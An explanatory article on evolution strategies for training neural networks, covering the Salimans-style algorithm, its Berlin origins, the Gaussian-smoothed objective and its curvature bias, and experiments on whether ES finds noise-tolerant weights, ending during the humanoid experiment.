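# Evolution strategies and their bias toward solutions that tolerate changes to the weights

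## What is an evolution strategy?

Evolution strategies (ES) are a family of methods for tuning many numbers at once by trial and error. An ES adds random noise to the current numbers, scores the noisy copies, and shifts the numbers toward the noise that scored well. Engineering students in Berlin devised the earliest version in the 1960s to find good shapes in a wind tunnel. Since 2017, researchers have used a descendant of it to train neural networks, the programs behind game-playing agents and chatbots. Most neural networks are instead trained using calculus, which can produce a different kind of network. ES scores a network only through copies with noise added to its numbers, called weights, so it tends to favour networks that still work when their weights change.

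### Weights, rewards and slopes

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic operations. Its weights, or parameters, are the adjustable numbers in that arithmetic, and training means finding good values for them. θ is the list of all the weights, and d is the number of weights, which ranges from thousands in a small robot controller to billions in a language model. The reward F(θ) is the score of the network with weights θ, and higher is better. A loss is a reward with the sign reversed, so lower is better.

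For many tasks, we can use calculus to find which way to change a network's weights to improve its performance. For example, when a network labels pictures of handwritten digits, its loss depends smoothly on every weight. The backpropagation algorithm works backwards from the loss through the network's layers to compute how fast the loss changes with each weight. These d slopes form the gradient. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes the gradient on a small random batch of examples, moves the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats with a fresh batch.

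Other tasks include a step that can't be differentiated. OpenAI's 2017 blog post *Evolution strategies as a scalable alternative to reinforcement learning* uses the video game Pong as an example. The policy, the network that picks the actions, receives the pixels on the screen and outputs the probability of moving the paddle up, down or not at all. The reward comes from the game, and nobody can backpropagate through the game. Policy-gradient reinforcement learning (RL) avoids this problem by randomising the actions. The agent samples its moves from the policy's probabilities over many games, and backpropagation through the policy alone then makes the moves that led to reward more likely.

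ES is usually compared with three policy-gradient algorithms. Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) limits how far each update can shift the policy's action probabilities. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) imposes a similar limit by clipping its objective, and it usually trains a second network to predict the expected reward. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), now common for language models, drops that second network and scores each response against other responses to the same prompt.

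Reward can be pictured as height on a landscape with one horizontal direction per weight, so that training moves uphill. Curvature is how fast the slope changes as the weights change. In a flat region, which has little curvature, a small step away from a good point barely lowers the reward. In a sharp region, a small step can lower it drastically. Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator*, imagine two paths that climb equally well, only one of which requires precise weights. If the noise is large enough, ES can follow only the path that tolerates imprecise weights, because too many of the noisy copies fall off the other one.

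### The algorithm

The form of ES that most recent work uses comes from Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, the OpenAI paper that the blog post introduces. Training keeps a single list of weights θ, the centre. The designer chooses a population size N, a noise scale σ and a learning rate α, and the program then repeats four steps:

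1. Draw N noise vectors ε₁ to ε_N. Each one holds d independent random numbers from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
2. Build N offspring, θ + σεᵢ, and run each of them on the task to get its score, F(θ + σεᵢ).
3. Multiply each noise vector by the score of its offspring, add up the results, and divide by Nσ. This gives an estimate of the slope.
4. Move the centre by α times that estimate, and throw the offspring away.

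In one line:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\frac{1}{N\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{N} F(\theta+\sigma\varepsilon_i)\,\varepsilon_i$$

The resemblance to biological evolution is weak, because no offspring survives to have offspring of its own. Zhang, Clune and Stanley (2017), in *On the Relationship Between the OpenAI Evolution Strategy and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, prefer the word "pseudo-offspring" because the whole population merges back into one point at every step. Noise vectors that score badly also contribute to that step, since a bad score is evidence for moving the opposite way.

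None of the four steps uses backpropagation. ES needs only a single score for each list of weights, so the task can be a video game or a program that checks whether an answer is right. OpenAI describes RL as "guess and check" on actions and ES as "guess and check" on parameters. A policy-gradient method chooses randomly at every move of a game, whereas ES adds random noise to the weights once, before the game starts, and the offspring plays the whole game with that noise fixed.

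This difference matters most when games are long. Salimans and colleagues show that the variance of a simple policy-gradient estimate grows almost in proportion to the number of moves, while the corresponding term for ES does not depend on the number of moves. RL practitioners can reduce the variance with methods such as giving less weight to later rewards, but these can bias the estimate when an early move has lasting effects.

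### One step by hand

Suppose a network has a single weight x and its reward is F(x) = −(x − 1)², so the best weight is 1. The centre is at 0, where the reward is −1, and σ = 0.1. The two noise draws are +1 and −1.

The offspring are then 0.1 and −0.1. Their scores are −(0.1 − 1)² = −0.81 and −(−0.1 − 1)² = −1.21. Multiplying each score by its noise and adding the products gives (−0.81)(+1) + (−1.21)(−1) = 0.40. Dividing by Nσ = 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 gives an estimated slope of 2.0. The exact slope of F is −2(x − 1), which is also 2 at x = 0. With a learning rate of 0.1, the centre moves to 0.2, where the reward is −0.64.

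The match is exact only because the draws happened to be +1 and −1. Draws of +0.5 and −0.5 would have given an estimate of 0.5, and draws of +1.5 and −1.5 would have given 4.5. The average over many such pairs approaches 2.0. Unpaired draws can give much worse estimates. For example, noise of +1 and +0.5 produces scores of −0.81 and −0.9025 and an estimate of about −6.3, which has the wrong sign because both scores are negative and both draws are positive.

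Practical versions of ES guard against this. Salimans and colleagues always evaluate noise in mirrored pairs, +ε and −ε, as in the example. They also replace raw scores with ranks, so that one extremely good or bad offspring cannot dominate the average. The code sample in OpenAI's post instead subtracts the mean score and divides by the standard deviation. Subtracting the mean alone turns the −6.3 into a small positive number.

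With millions of weights, the estimate becomes far less accurate, because almost all of any random vector points in directions unrelated to the slope. Zhang and colleagues trained a network with 3,274,634 weights on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and compared the ES estimate with the true gradient from backpropagation. With 10,000 offspring per step, the estimate's correlation with the gradient on the same batch of images averaged 3.9%, while two gradients that SGD computes on different batches correlate at about 39%. After 2,000 steps, ES still reached 96.99% accuracy, against 98.69% for SGD. The errors point in new random directions at each step, so they largely cancel over a long run, while the small correct part adds up.

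ES takes more computation than backpropagation. In OpenAI's preliminary tests on MNIST, it was up to 1,000 times slower, and OpenAI proposed it only for problems where the exact gradient is unavailable.

### From the wind tunnel to language models

ES began as a way of running physical experiments. *Evolution strategies* (Beyer and Schwefel, 2002) traces it to students at the Technical University of Berlin, chiefly Ingo Rechenberg and Schwefel. The decisive test, in June 1964, used a jointed plate in turbulent air. Each step changed all the variables at once, slightly and at random, and the new setting was kept if it was no worse than the old one. This beat both a method that adjusted one variable at a time and a method that followed estimated slopes. A later application produced a hot-water nozzle with a shape so odd that it took a while for anyone to understand why it worked.

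Rechenberg's 1971 dissertation gave the first theory of evolution strategies. It showed that, on his test functions, the speed of progress falls in inverse proportion to the number of variables, a result that troubled researchers for decades. A few years later, Schwefel's dissertation replaced the single offspring in each generation with many. One of his reasons was that parallel computers could score them all at the same time, though by Beyer and Schwefel's account hardly any expert then expected commercial parallel computing before the end of the century.

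Those early forms kept the best candidates and discarded the rest. Natural evolution strategies, which Daan Wierstra and colleagues developed from 2008, treat the offspring as samples from a probability distribution and use every score to adjust the distribution's mean and spread. Salimans and colleagues simplified this method by fixing the spread, σ, and moving only the mean, because they saw no benefit from adapting σ. Lehman and colleagues point out that the offspring then cannot cluster more tightly to fit a narrow region, so training has to find regions wide enough to contain them.

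Before 2017, researchers commonly thought that evolutionary methods stopped working well beyond about 10,000 weights. Salimans and colleagues applied ES to much larger networks, on simulated robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator and on 51 Atari games. On the robots, ES matched TRPO's final performance but used up to ten times as much data on the harder tasks. On Atari, it beat A3C, a leading RL method of the time, on 23 games and lost on 28. Its great advantage was that it ran fast across many machines, because they needed to exchange only scores. If every machine has the others' random seeds, it can regenerate their noise itself. Teaching a simulated humanoid to walk took about 11 hours on one 18-core computer and 10 minutes on 1,440 cores.

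Until 2025, most applications stayed at a few million weights or fewer. Then, in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used ES to fine-tune language models, which means training existing models further on a particular task. They adjusted every weight in models of half a billion to 14 billion weights, and reported results that matched or beat RL on several tasks. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) published the paper in 2026. The method is simpler than the 2017 version because it doesn't use mirrored pairs or ranking. Each offspring always picks its most probable next word, so differences in score come only from the noise in the weights.

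The code that Salimans and colleagues released uses 10,000 offspring per step, with σ = 0.02 in the humanoid experiment. Qiu and colleagues found that, surprisingly, 30 offspring with σ = 0.001 were enough for models thousands of times larger. They guess that so few suffice because fine-tuning a language model is a problem of low intrinsic dimension, meaning that relatively few of the billions of directions matter for the new task.

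A second group went toward larger populations. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, attack a practical bottleneck: every offspring needs its own noise for every weight, and moving all those numbers around leaves a graphics processor mostly waiting. Their method, EGGROLL, builds the noise for each matrix of weights by multiplying two thin matrices. For a matrix of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, the thinnest version stores 2,000 random numbers in place of a million. The offspring can then share most of their computation. Sarkar and colleagues report a hundredfold gain in training speed for billion-weight models at large population sizes, and in one experiment, which trained a language model from scratch, they scored 1,048,576 offspring per step. (They put the largest population in Salimans and colleagues' work at 1,440, which is the number of cores in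 the humanoid run; the 10,000 comes from the released code.)

In *Hyper-ES*, Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) call applying plain ES directly to billion-weight models "highly ineffective", arguing that most random noise is nearly perpendicular to any useful direction. They first run a few rounds of gradient-based fine-tuning that take little compute, then use ES to search only among combinations of the directions those rounds found. Their objection seems to conflict with the results obtained with 30 offspring, possibly because the groups tried different tasks and models.

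### The cloud and the centre

The four steps score only the offspring, which form a cloud around the centre, and they raise the average reward of that cloud. Once training ends, the developer deploys the centre alone.

*The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) reports that when ES fine-tunes a language model, every offspring can score worse than the centre, step after step, while the centre keeps improving. Adding a second weight to the hand-worked example shows how this can happen. Let the reward be F(x, y) = −(x − 1)² − 100y², which is gentle in x and very sharp in y. Put the centre at (0, 0), where the reward is −1, keep σ = 0.1, and draw the four noise vectors (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The scores are −1.81, −2.21, −1.81 and −2.21, all worse than the centre's because the noise in y lowers each one by 1. The estimated slope is still 2.0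 in x and 0 in y, which matches the true slope at the centre, and a learning rate of 0.1 moves the centre to (0.2, 0), where the reward is −0.64.

In this example, noise in y hurts performance by the same amount wherever the centre sits along x, so it doesn't affect where the centre moves. In a real network, the harm from noise varies with the centre's position, and the average over the cloud includes it. It is an open question whether training on the cloud steers the centre, which is the network people end up using, to places where noise does little harm, and whether a network from such a place is better for people who will never add noise to it.

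## What does an evolution strategy maximise?

The offspring's average score is a function of the centre's weights, and ES climbs this function rather than the reward. We can work out its value and slope to find when noisy offspring push the centre toward weights that tolerate noise.

### The average over the cloud

Fix a centre θ and a noise scale σ. The smoothed objective F_σ(θ) is the average score of the offspring over every possible draw of the noise:

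$$F_\sigma(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,I)}\big[F(\theta+\sigma\varepsilon)\big]$$

𝔼 stands for the average, and N(0, I) is the Gaussian distribution that ES draws its noise from. Salimans and colleagues describe F_σ as a "Gaussian-blurred" version of F. It replaces the reward at each point with a weighted average of the rewards nearby.

Averaging a loss over the cloud removes its fine detail. *Gaussian smoothing gradient descent for minimizing functions (GSmoothGD)* (Starnes, Dereventsov and Webster, 2024) uses the example x⁴ − 2x² + cos(2πx), where the cosine adds a ripple that gives the loss four valleys. Averaging multiplies the ripple by e^(−2π²σ²), which is 0.82 at σ = 0.1 and less than 0.001 at σ = 0.6, where only one valley remains.

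Blurring can also move the best point. Choromanski, Rowland and colleagues (2018), in *Structured Evolution with Compact Architectures for Scalable Policy Optimization*, note that the highest value of F_σ can't exceed the highest value of F, since an average can't exceed the largest value in it. The two functions need not peak at nearby weights, however. Suppose a network has one weight, and its reward is the sum of two bell-shaped peaks at −0.1 and +0.1, each with height 1 and standard deviation 0.05. With σ = 0.1, the smoothed objective has a single maximum, at 0. The offspring there score 0.60 on average, while the centre itself scores 0.27.

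Here the average offspring outscores the centre, whereas in the previous section's two-weight example the centre outscored all its offspring. A high average therefore doesn't guarantee a good centre, and a developer who deploys the centre here gets the worse network. Lehman and colleagues found the same thing on a ring-shaped peak, where ES with wide noise settled over the hole in the middle.

### A slope without derivatives of the reward

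To climb F_σ, ES needs its gradient. Let z = θ + σε be the weights of an offspring. Averaging over the noise is the same as integrating over every possible z, with each one weighted by how likely ES is to draw it:

$$F_\sigma(\theta)=\int F(z)\,p_\theta(z)\,dz,\qquad p_\theta(z)=(2\pi\sigma^2)^{-d/2}\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\|z-\theta\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big)$$

Here ‖z − θ‖ is the distance between the offspring and the centre. The centre θ now appears only in the density p. The score F(z) of a network with weights z doesn't depend on θ, so moving the centre only changes how often ES draws that network.

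The derivative therefore falls on the Gaussian density, whose formula we know:

$$\nabla_\theta\,p_\theta(z)=\frac{z-\theta}{\sigma^2}\,p_\theta(z)$$

Putting this into the integral gives the average of F(z)(z − θ)/σ². Since z − θ = σε, one factor of σ cancels:

$$\nabla F_\sigma(\theta)=\frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[F(\theta+\sigma\varepsilon)\,\varepsilon\big]$$

The ES update in the previous section estimates this average from N draws. The derivation never differentiates F or assumes that F has a derivative.

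The benefit of smoothing is clear when the reward jumps. Let F(x) be 0 when x is negative and 1 otherwise, like a checker that marks an answer wrong or right. F has zero slope on both sides of the jump, so gradient ascent on F never moves. But F_σ is the expected fraction of offspring that land above 0, which rises smoothly as the centre moves right. With σ = 0.1 and the centre at 0, the slope of F_σ is about 4.

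When F does have a slope, there is a second way to write the same gradient, known as Stein's lemma:

$$\nabla F_\sigma(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla F(\theta+\sigma\varepsilon)\big]$$

ES follows the slope of the reward averaged over the cloud of perturbed weights, whereas gradient descent follows the slope at the cloud's centre. *Direct From Darwin* (2026) traces this smoothing to Russell Lande's work in the 1970s on how the average traits of a biological population evolve. If the traits follow a Gaussian distribution, selection moves their average up a fitness landscape smoothed by the population's own spread.

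Noise averages to zero, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change the expected update. ES can therefore subtract the centre's score from each offspring's score, or score mirrored pairs. Choromanski and colleagues show that neither method is always more accurate. With the same number of evaluations, subtracting the centre's score can do better when the reward is a straight slope, while mirrored pairs do better at the top or bottom of a parabola, where they give the correct slope, exactly zero.

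All these estimates are correct on average for the slope of F_σ, but they are biased for the slope of F (Gao and Sener, 2022, *Generalizing Gaussian Smoothing for Random Search*). A bigger population makes ES follow F_σ more accurately, but it doesn't bring F_σ any closer to F. Only a smaller σ does that, and it makes the estimates noisier (*Harnessing Bounded-Support Evolution Strategies for Policy Refinement*, 2025).

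### Curvature lowers the average, and changes in curvature move the centre

For small σ, we can approximate the score of an offspring using the slope and curvature at the centre:

$$F(\theta+\sigma\varepsilon)\approx F(\theta)+\sigma\,\nabla F(\theta)\cdot\varepsilon+\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\varepsilon^{\top}H(\theta)\,\varepsilon$$

H is the Hessian, a d × d table of second derivatives. Its diagonal entries are the curvatures along each weight, and the other entries describe how pairs of weights interact. Now average over the noise. The slope term disappears, because the noise goes uphill as often as downhill. In the last term, the noise in two different weights multiplies to zero on average, while the square of the noise in one weight averages to 1. Only the diagonal of H survives, and its sum is called the trace:

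$$F_\sigma(\theta)\approx F(\theta)+\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}\,H(\theta)$$

The next correction is of order σ⁴. At a peak the curvatures are negative, so the perturbed weights score lower on average than the centre. The trace adds up curvature over all d directions, so a thousand mildly curved directions can lower the average as much as one very sharp one.

The reward F(x, y) = −(x − 1)² − 100y² from the previous section has curvatures of −2 and −200, so the trace of its Hessian is −202. With σ = 0.1, the formula predicts an average of −1 − 1.01 = −2.01 for a centre at (0, 0). The four offspring there averaged exactly −2.01.

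To see where ES goes, we need the slope of this approximation:

$$\nabla F_\sigma(\theta)\approx\nabla F(\theta)+\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\nabla\,\mathrm{tr}\,H(\theta)$$

The first term is the ordinary gradient. The second comes from averaging over a cloud and depends on how curvature changes from place to place. Where the curvature is the same everywhere, the second term is zero, however sharp the peak. This is why the noise in y had no effect on where the centre moved in the example. Kaya and Hashemi (2026) prove in *EGGROLL, Unrolled* that for any quadratic reward, which has constant curvature, the expected ES update equals the plain gradient at every noise scale.

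A small change to the example brings the push to life. Let F(x, y) = −(x − 1)² − 100x²y². The best point is still (1, 0), with a reward of 0, and a ridge runs along y = 0. But the curvature across the ridge is now −200x², so the ridge gets sharper as x grows. With σ = 0.1, the average along the ridge works out exactly:

$$F_\sigma(x,0)=-(x-1)^2-x^2-0.02$$

The smoothed reward is highest at x = 0.5. At (1, 0) the plain gradient is zero, so gradient descent stops there. The ES gradient at that point is −2 in x, so ES moves along the ridge toward its wider part. The reward at the centre falls by 0.25, but the average over the perturbed points rises from −1.02 to −0.52. With σ = 0.01, the smoothed reward peaks at x = 0.99, so the strength of the preference depends heavily on the noise scale.

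### Two peaks of different widths

On the ridge, the centre can trade reward for tolerance gradually. Often a network might instead find one of several separate solutions, some higher and some broader. Suppose the reward has two bell-shaped peaks, a tall narrow one with height a = 1 and width w = 0.05, and a low broad one with height a = 0.6 and width w = 0.5.

Blurring a Gaussian bell with Gaussian noise gives another bell, whose squared width is w² + σ². The volume under the bell stays the same, so the height must fall to make up for the extra width:

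$$\text{smoothed height}=a\left(\frac{w^2}{w^2+\sigma^2}\right)^{d/2}$$

| Weights (d) | Noise scale σ | Tall narrow peak | Low broad peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.0003 | 0.49 |

With one weight, the narrow peak has the higher average until σ reaches about 0.068. Beyond that, so much of the cloud lies on the narrow peak's sides that the broad peak has the higher average. The small-σ approximation doesn't work here because it treats the peak as a parabola that falls without limit. At σ = 0.1, most of the cloud lies outside the range where that holds, and the approximation gives the narrow peak an average of −1.

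With ten weights, the broad peak already scores higher at σ = 0.02. Noise in each direction reduces the narrow peak's score by the same fraction, and these reductions multiply. The noise scale at which the two peaks tie is roughly 0.05/√d for d weights, so it falls to about 0.016 with ten weights and 0.0016 with a thousand. An offspring's typical distance from the centre is σ√d, so even a little noise per weight produces a long step when there are many weights.

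This calculation assumes that the narrow peak is equally narrow in every direction. If it is narrow in only k of the d directions and the reward doesn't change along the rest, k replaces d in the formula. For a network with billions of weights, the bias toward the wider peak could therefore be weak or overwhelming at the same σ, depending on how many directions affect the reward.

Sarkar and colleagues reach the same 1/√d scale from a different starting point. They study ES as the number of weights grows, assuming that the slope at the centre and the length of the weight vector stay bounded. If σ shrinks faster than 1/√d, the ES update converges to the plain gradient, and the preference for tolerant weights disappears. If σ shrinks at exactly that rate, the update keeps a contribution from changes in curvature. If σ shrinks more slowly, they show that this contribution grows without limit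 for some smooth rewards.

These results describe trends as networks grow, and they don't determine which case a particular training run falls into. At σ = 0.001, the offspring of a model with 14 billion weights lie about 118 units from the centre. Only an experiment can show whether the reward changes much over that distance.

ES also may not find the peak with the higher average, because it moves uphill from wherever it starts. For example, if the two peaks are one unit apart, their rewards are added together, and σ = 0.1, then with one weight the smoothed narrow peak has a slope of up to 2.4, while the broad peak slopes the other way at only 0.33. A centre that starts on the narrow peak therefore stays there, even though the broad peak has the higher average.

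With ten weights, the sides of the smoothed narrow peak reach a slope of only 0.0017, while the broad peak contributes a slope of 0.28. The narrow peak is no longer a separate hill, so the centre moves off it towards the broad one. In this case ES avoids the sharp solution without comparing the two, because the centre can't stay at the narrow peak.

Biologists call a related effect "survival of the flattest". A flatter peak can dominate a narrow one even when its maximum is lower, because offspring of the narrow peak land in low-fitness regions more often. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) works this out for a population that reproduces according to fitness, with Gaussian mutations and a Gaussian fitness peak. The result parallels the two-peak example but doesn't prove anything about ES, because that population keeps many variants alive at once, whereas ES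 merges its offspring into a single centre after each step.

### Noise that can shrink

So far σ has been fixed. Some evolution strategies learn it during training, and this can remove the preference. The effect of σ on the average follows an exact rule:

$$\frac{\partial F_\sigma}{\partial\sigma}=\sigma\,\mathrm{tr}\,H_\sigma$$

H_σ is the Hessian of the smoothed objective. Starnes and colleagues identify this rule with the heat equation, under which sharper hot spots cool faster. At the top of a smoothed peak, the trace of H_σ is negative, so reducing σ raises the average. A method that adjusts σ to improve the average will therefore reduce σ there.

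In the one-weight example, a cloud centred on the narrow peak has an average reward of 0.45 at σ = 0.1. If the method cuts σ to 0.02, the average rises to 0.93, which is higher than any average the broad peak can give. The weights look more robust only because the method disturbs them less. Lehman and colleagues point out that ES with fixed noise avoids this loophole. Gao and Sener describe the limiting case: if the cloud may collapse to a point, optimising its average amounts to optimising the reward itself.

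Learned noise doesn't always shrink. A method that follows the rule will widen its cloud around the foot of a peak, where the curvature is positive. The best-known adaptive method, covariance matrix adaptation (CMA-ES), also learns the shape of the cloud, so it can use little noise in directions where the reward is sharp and more noise elsewhere. According to *Stability of equilibria in discrete-time modified-gradient systems and the multivariate breeder's equation* (2026), the smoothed objective changes whenever the shape of the cloud does. The centre of the cloud is therefore climbing an objective that changes as the method adapts, and any pressure toward solutions that tolerate changes to the weights lasts only as long as the noise stays wide.

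Fixed noise leaves a smaller loophole, since the same noise matters less as a network's weights grow. Salimans and colleagues apply weight decay, which pulls every weight toward zero, to stop the weights from growing very large compared to the noise.

### Ranks and z-scores

Most versions of ES process the scores before using them. OpenAI's code sample, for example, converts them to z-scores by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. With mirrored pairs, subtracting the mean has no effect, because it shifts both scores in a pair equally. Dividing by the standard deviation changes the size of the step but not its direction. Kaya and Hashemi prove both points.

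Z-scoring tilts the average update slightly because the standard deviation comes from the same random offspring as the step, so unusually large steps can coincide with unusually large divisors. Kaya and Hashemi show that, under mild conditions, this tilt shrinks in proportion to 1/N. In tests on two small blocks of weights in a language model with 0.6 billion weights, they found that with 128 noise directions the average z-scored update had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9997 with the raw one, where 1 means the same direction. Z-scoring therefore mainly changes how fast the centre moves and has much less effect on what it moves toward.

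Unlike raw scores, ranks reflect only how often an offspring loses to the others, not by how much. If the worst offspring's score falls from 5 to −1,000, its rank stays the same. Salimans and colleagues found that using ranks also makes ES less likely to get stuck in local optima early in training.

Using ranks instead of raw scores can change how far ES stays from weights that score very badly. Suppose a walking robot has one weight, x. Below x = 1, a larger weight makes it walk faster, and its score is x. At 1 or above, it falls over and scores −1,000. Suppose also that σ = 0.1 and the population is large enough for the averages to be exact. With raw scores, ES stops at about x = 0.59, roughly 4σ below the edge, where only about one offspring in 40,000 falls. With ranks, it stops at about x = 0.91, and roughly a fifth of the offspring fall at every step.

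Ranks weaken the penalty for rare disasters, but they don't remove the preference for tolerant weights, since the rank version still keeps some distance from the edge. With ranks, ES also no longer maximises F_σ as defined above, because a network's value depends on which other networks are in the population. Reshaping the scores this way is optional, and Choromanski and colleagues trained their robot controllers without it.

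### Low-rank noise

EGGROLL, the method of Sarkar and colleagues, builds the noise for each matrix of weights from two thin matrices, A and B:

$$E=\frac{1}{\sqrt r}\,AB^{\top}$$

A and B each have r columns, where the rank r can be as low as 1. This noise gives every weight the same variance as before, with no correlation between any two weights. The (σ²/2) tr H term depends only on those two properties, so low-rank noise gives the same leading-order penalty for curvature.

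Rank-one noise and ordinary noise still produce clouds of different shapes. At rank one, the noise in a single weight is the product of two Gaussian numbers, which is often close to zero and occasionally very large. If the two peaks from the earlier example depend on just one weight in a matrix, then at σ = 0.1 the offspring under ordinary noise score 0.45 on average at the narrow peak and 0.59 at the broad one. Under rank-one noise the averages are 0.61 and 0.59, so the narrow peak now scores higher. This is because more of the offspring land near the centre, and the few that land far away can't do worse than miss the peak.

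Low-rank noise also changes the update. The derivation above relied on the derivative of a Gaussian density being the density times the noise, up to a constant. Low-rank noise lacks that property, but EGGROLL still multiplies each score by the noise. Kaya and Hashemi prove that such an update follows the slope of some objective for every reward only if the noise is equally likely to point in every direction. Low-rank noise isn't, so for some rewards the average EGGROLL update doesn't follow the slope of any objective.

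Gao and Sener proposed flipping a fair coin for each weight to decide whether to add or subtract a fixed amount, but didn't know whether this corresponds to a smoothed objective. The theorem implies that in general it doesn't, because coin-flip noise also favours some directions.

To show that this can matter, Kaya and Hashemi built a reward from cosines on a 2 × 2 matrix of weights. The reward's peak is at zero and stays there after averaging over rank-one noise, but the rank-one update pushes the centre away from the peak along one direction, while the rank-two update pulls it back. They chose the reward to make this effect appear, and used noise wide enough to reach well beyond the top of the peak. For small σ, the extra term is proportional to σ²/r, and it is zero for quadratic rewards.

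Tests on language models suggest that the rank matters much less than the noise scale. On blocks of 16 × 16 weights, Kaya and Hashemi found a cosine similarity of about 0.98 between the average update and the gradient from backpropagation at every rank from one to eight. Smoothing therefore barely changed the update's direction, though noise in 256 weights disturbs a model far less than noise in all of them.

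In whole-model training, raising the rank from one to eight brought no consistent gain. Raising σ from 0.001 to 0.004 cut the final training reward by 70 to 100%. For a model with 1.7 billion weights on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the reward fell from 0.96 to 0.28. At σ = 0.004, the noise was too wide for ES to train these models well, whatever the rank.

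## Do evolution strategies find policies that tolerate changes to their weights?

On control tasks, ES has usually produced networks that keep more of their reward under weight noise than those from policy-gradient methods. The advantage has ranged from more than thirtyfold to none. Lehman and colleagues first made the claim in 2017. They tested it on reward functions of only two weights, where they could watch the centre of the search distribution move, and then on a simulated humanoid.

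### Landscapes with two weights

Lehman and colleagues compared ES at several noise scales with finite differences, a method that changes each weight by a small amount, measures how the reward changes, and updates the weights to increase it. Finite differences approximates the gradient at the current weights, so they used it to represent gradient ascent.

The Donut is the ring-shaped peak from the previous section, a round hill with a small pit of zero reward in place of its summit. With σ = 0.16, the centre of the search distribution settled in the middle of the pit. With σ = 0.04, it stopped on the ring, just far enough out to keep the offspring clear of the pit. With σ = 0.002, it stopped at the pit's edge, much as finite differences did.

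On the Narrowing Path, reward rises to the right along a ridge that steadily narrows. Finite differences followed the ridge to its end. ES with σ = 0.12 stopped early, where a good share of its offspring still landed on the ridge, and ES with less noise got further. On the ridge in the previous section, the centre likewise stopped halfway to the best point. This is a real drawback for anyone who wants the single best network, since ES with wide noise never reaches the better solutions further along.

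The noise helps in Fleeting Peaks, where reward again rises to the right but a series of small peaks interrupts the climb. Finite differences got stuck on the first peak, as did ES with σ = 0.002. With σ = 0.048, ES moved from one small peak to the next and got stuck on the last. With σ = 0.16, it passed over all of them and reached the highest region, because such small peaks barely change the average reward over widely spread samples.

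In the Gradient Gap, a flat strip of zero reward separates the start from a better region. Finite differences stopped at the strip. ES with σ = 0.18 crossed it, because some of its offspring landed on the far side and scored well. To check that wide noise doesn't simply push the centre forward, Lehman and colleagues built a control, the Gradient Cliff, which has the same edge but no better region beyond it. ES stayed on the high-reward side of the edge. They also tested finite differences with momentum, which keeps the centre moving in the direction of its recent steps. With enough momentum, finite differences crossed the gap but also went over the cliff.

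Whether wide noise helps therefore depends on the landscape, and Lehman and colleagues didn't know whether real tasks look more like Fleeting Peaks or the Narrowing Path.

*Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (Nisioti, Cossu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar trade-off on a rippled landscape where two tasks alternate and only one peak solves both. With two weights and deep ripples, ES settled on the shared peak at σ = 0.4 but got stuck in a ripple at σ = 0.2. At σ = 0.8 it reached the peak but ended there in only 4 of 24 runs, because averaging over such widely spread samples merges the shared peak with its neighbours.

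They then used 128 weights and varied how many of them the ripples affected. With shallow ripples, ES succeeded in all 24 runs even when the ripples affected every weight. With the deepest ripples, it succeeded in all 24 runs with up to 16 affected weights, in 17 runs with 32, and in none with 64. So the search became harder as more weights mattered, not simply because there were many weights.

### Is the noise wide in a large network?

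Two-dimensional pictures can mislead about networks with many weights. They show the offspring filling a disc around the centre, some close to it and some far away, but with many weights nearly all the offspring lie in a thin shell, at almost the same distance σ√d from the centre. For a network with 167,000 weights and σ = 0.02, that distance is about 8.2, and it typically varies by only about 0.014 between offspring.

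Raisbeck, Allen and colleagues (2020), in *Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences*, use this fact to argue that the distinction Lehman and colleagues drew fades as networks grow. Their version of finite differences adds Gaussian noise to all the weights at once, as ES does, but divides each change in reward by the squared length of the noise. When every noise vector has the same length, this division only rescales the step, so the two methods move the centre in the same direction. Raisbeck and colleagues suspect that ES did well in 2017 because it followed the ordinary slope of the reward, and that averaging over a cloud contributed little.

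Raisbeck and colleagues' proof compares two methods that use the same noise, whereas Lehman and colleagues compared ES with a method that uses tiny steps. Raisbeck and colleagues accept that the shared estimate matches the slope at the centre only when σ is small. When σ is larger, both methods follow the slope of F_σ. They thought training was unlikely to work with noise that wide, but they ran no experiment.

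The dispute is therefore about whether the noise used in training counts as small for a real network. One test is to add that noise to the weights of trained networks. If the reward were close to linear across the range of the noise, the median perturbed copy would score about the same as the original network, whichever method trained it.

### The humanoid experiment

Lehman and colleagues ran this test on the MuJoCo humanoid, which is rewarded for walking quickly and energy-efficiently. Its controller had two hidden layers of 256 units and about 167,000 weights. They independently trained ten networks with each of three methods: ES, TRPO and a genetic algorithm. All the networks scored about 6,000, so no method could look more robust just because its networks walked better.

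The genetic algorithm keeps a population of networks instead of a single centre. In each generation it scored 12,501 networks, kept the best 5% and refilled the population with noisy copies of the survivors. Over 1,000 generations it used 62.5 million episodes, compared with 1 million for ES. TRPO used less simulation than either.

The genetic algorithm is a useful control because it varies its networks with the same kind of Gaussian weight noise as ES, but selects each network on its own score, regardless of how its neighbours score. If adding noise to the weights were enough to produce tolerant networks, the genetic algorithm would produce them too. TRPO is a different kind of control, since it follows the gradient of the reward and adds no noise to the weights.

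ES and the genetic algorithm weren't perfectly matched, because ES trained with σ = 0.02 while the genetic algorithm needed σ = 0.00224, about a ninth as large. With more noise, so few of the genetic algorithm's copies kept their parent's performance that its training became unstable. Lehman and colleagues took this as a sign that most networks for this task don't tolerate noise of 0.02.

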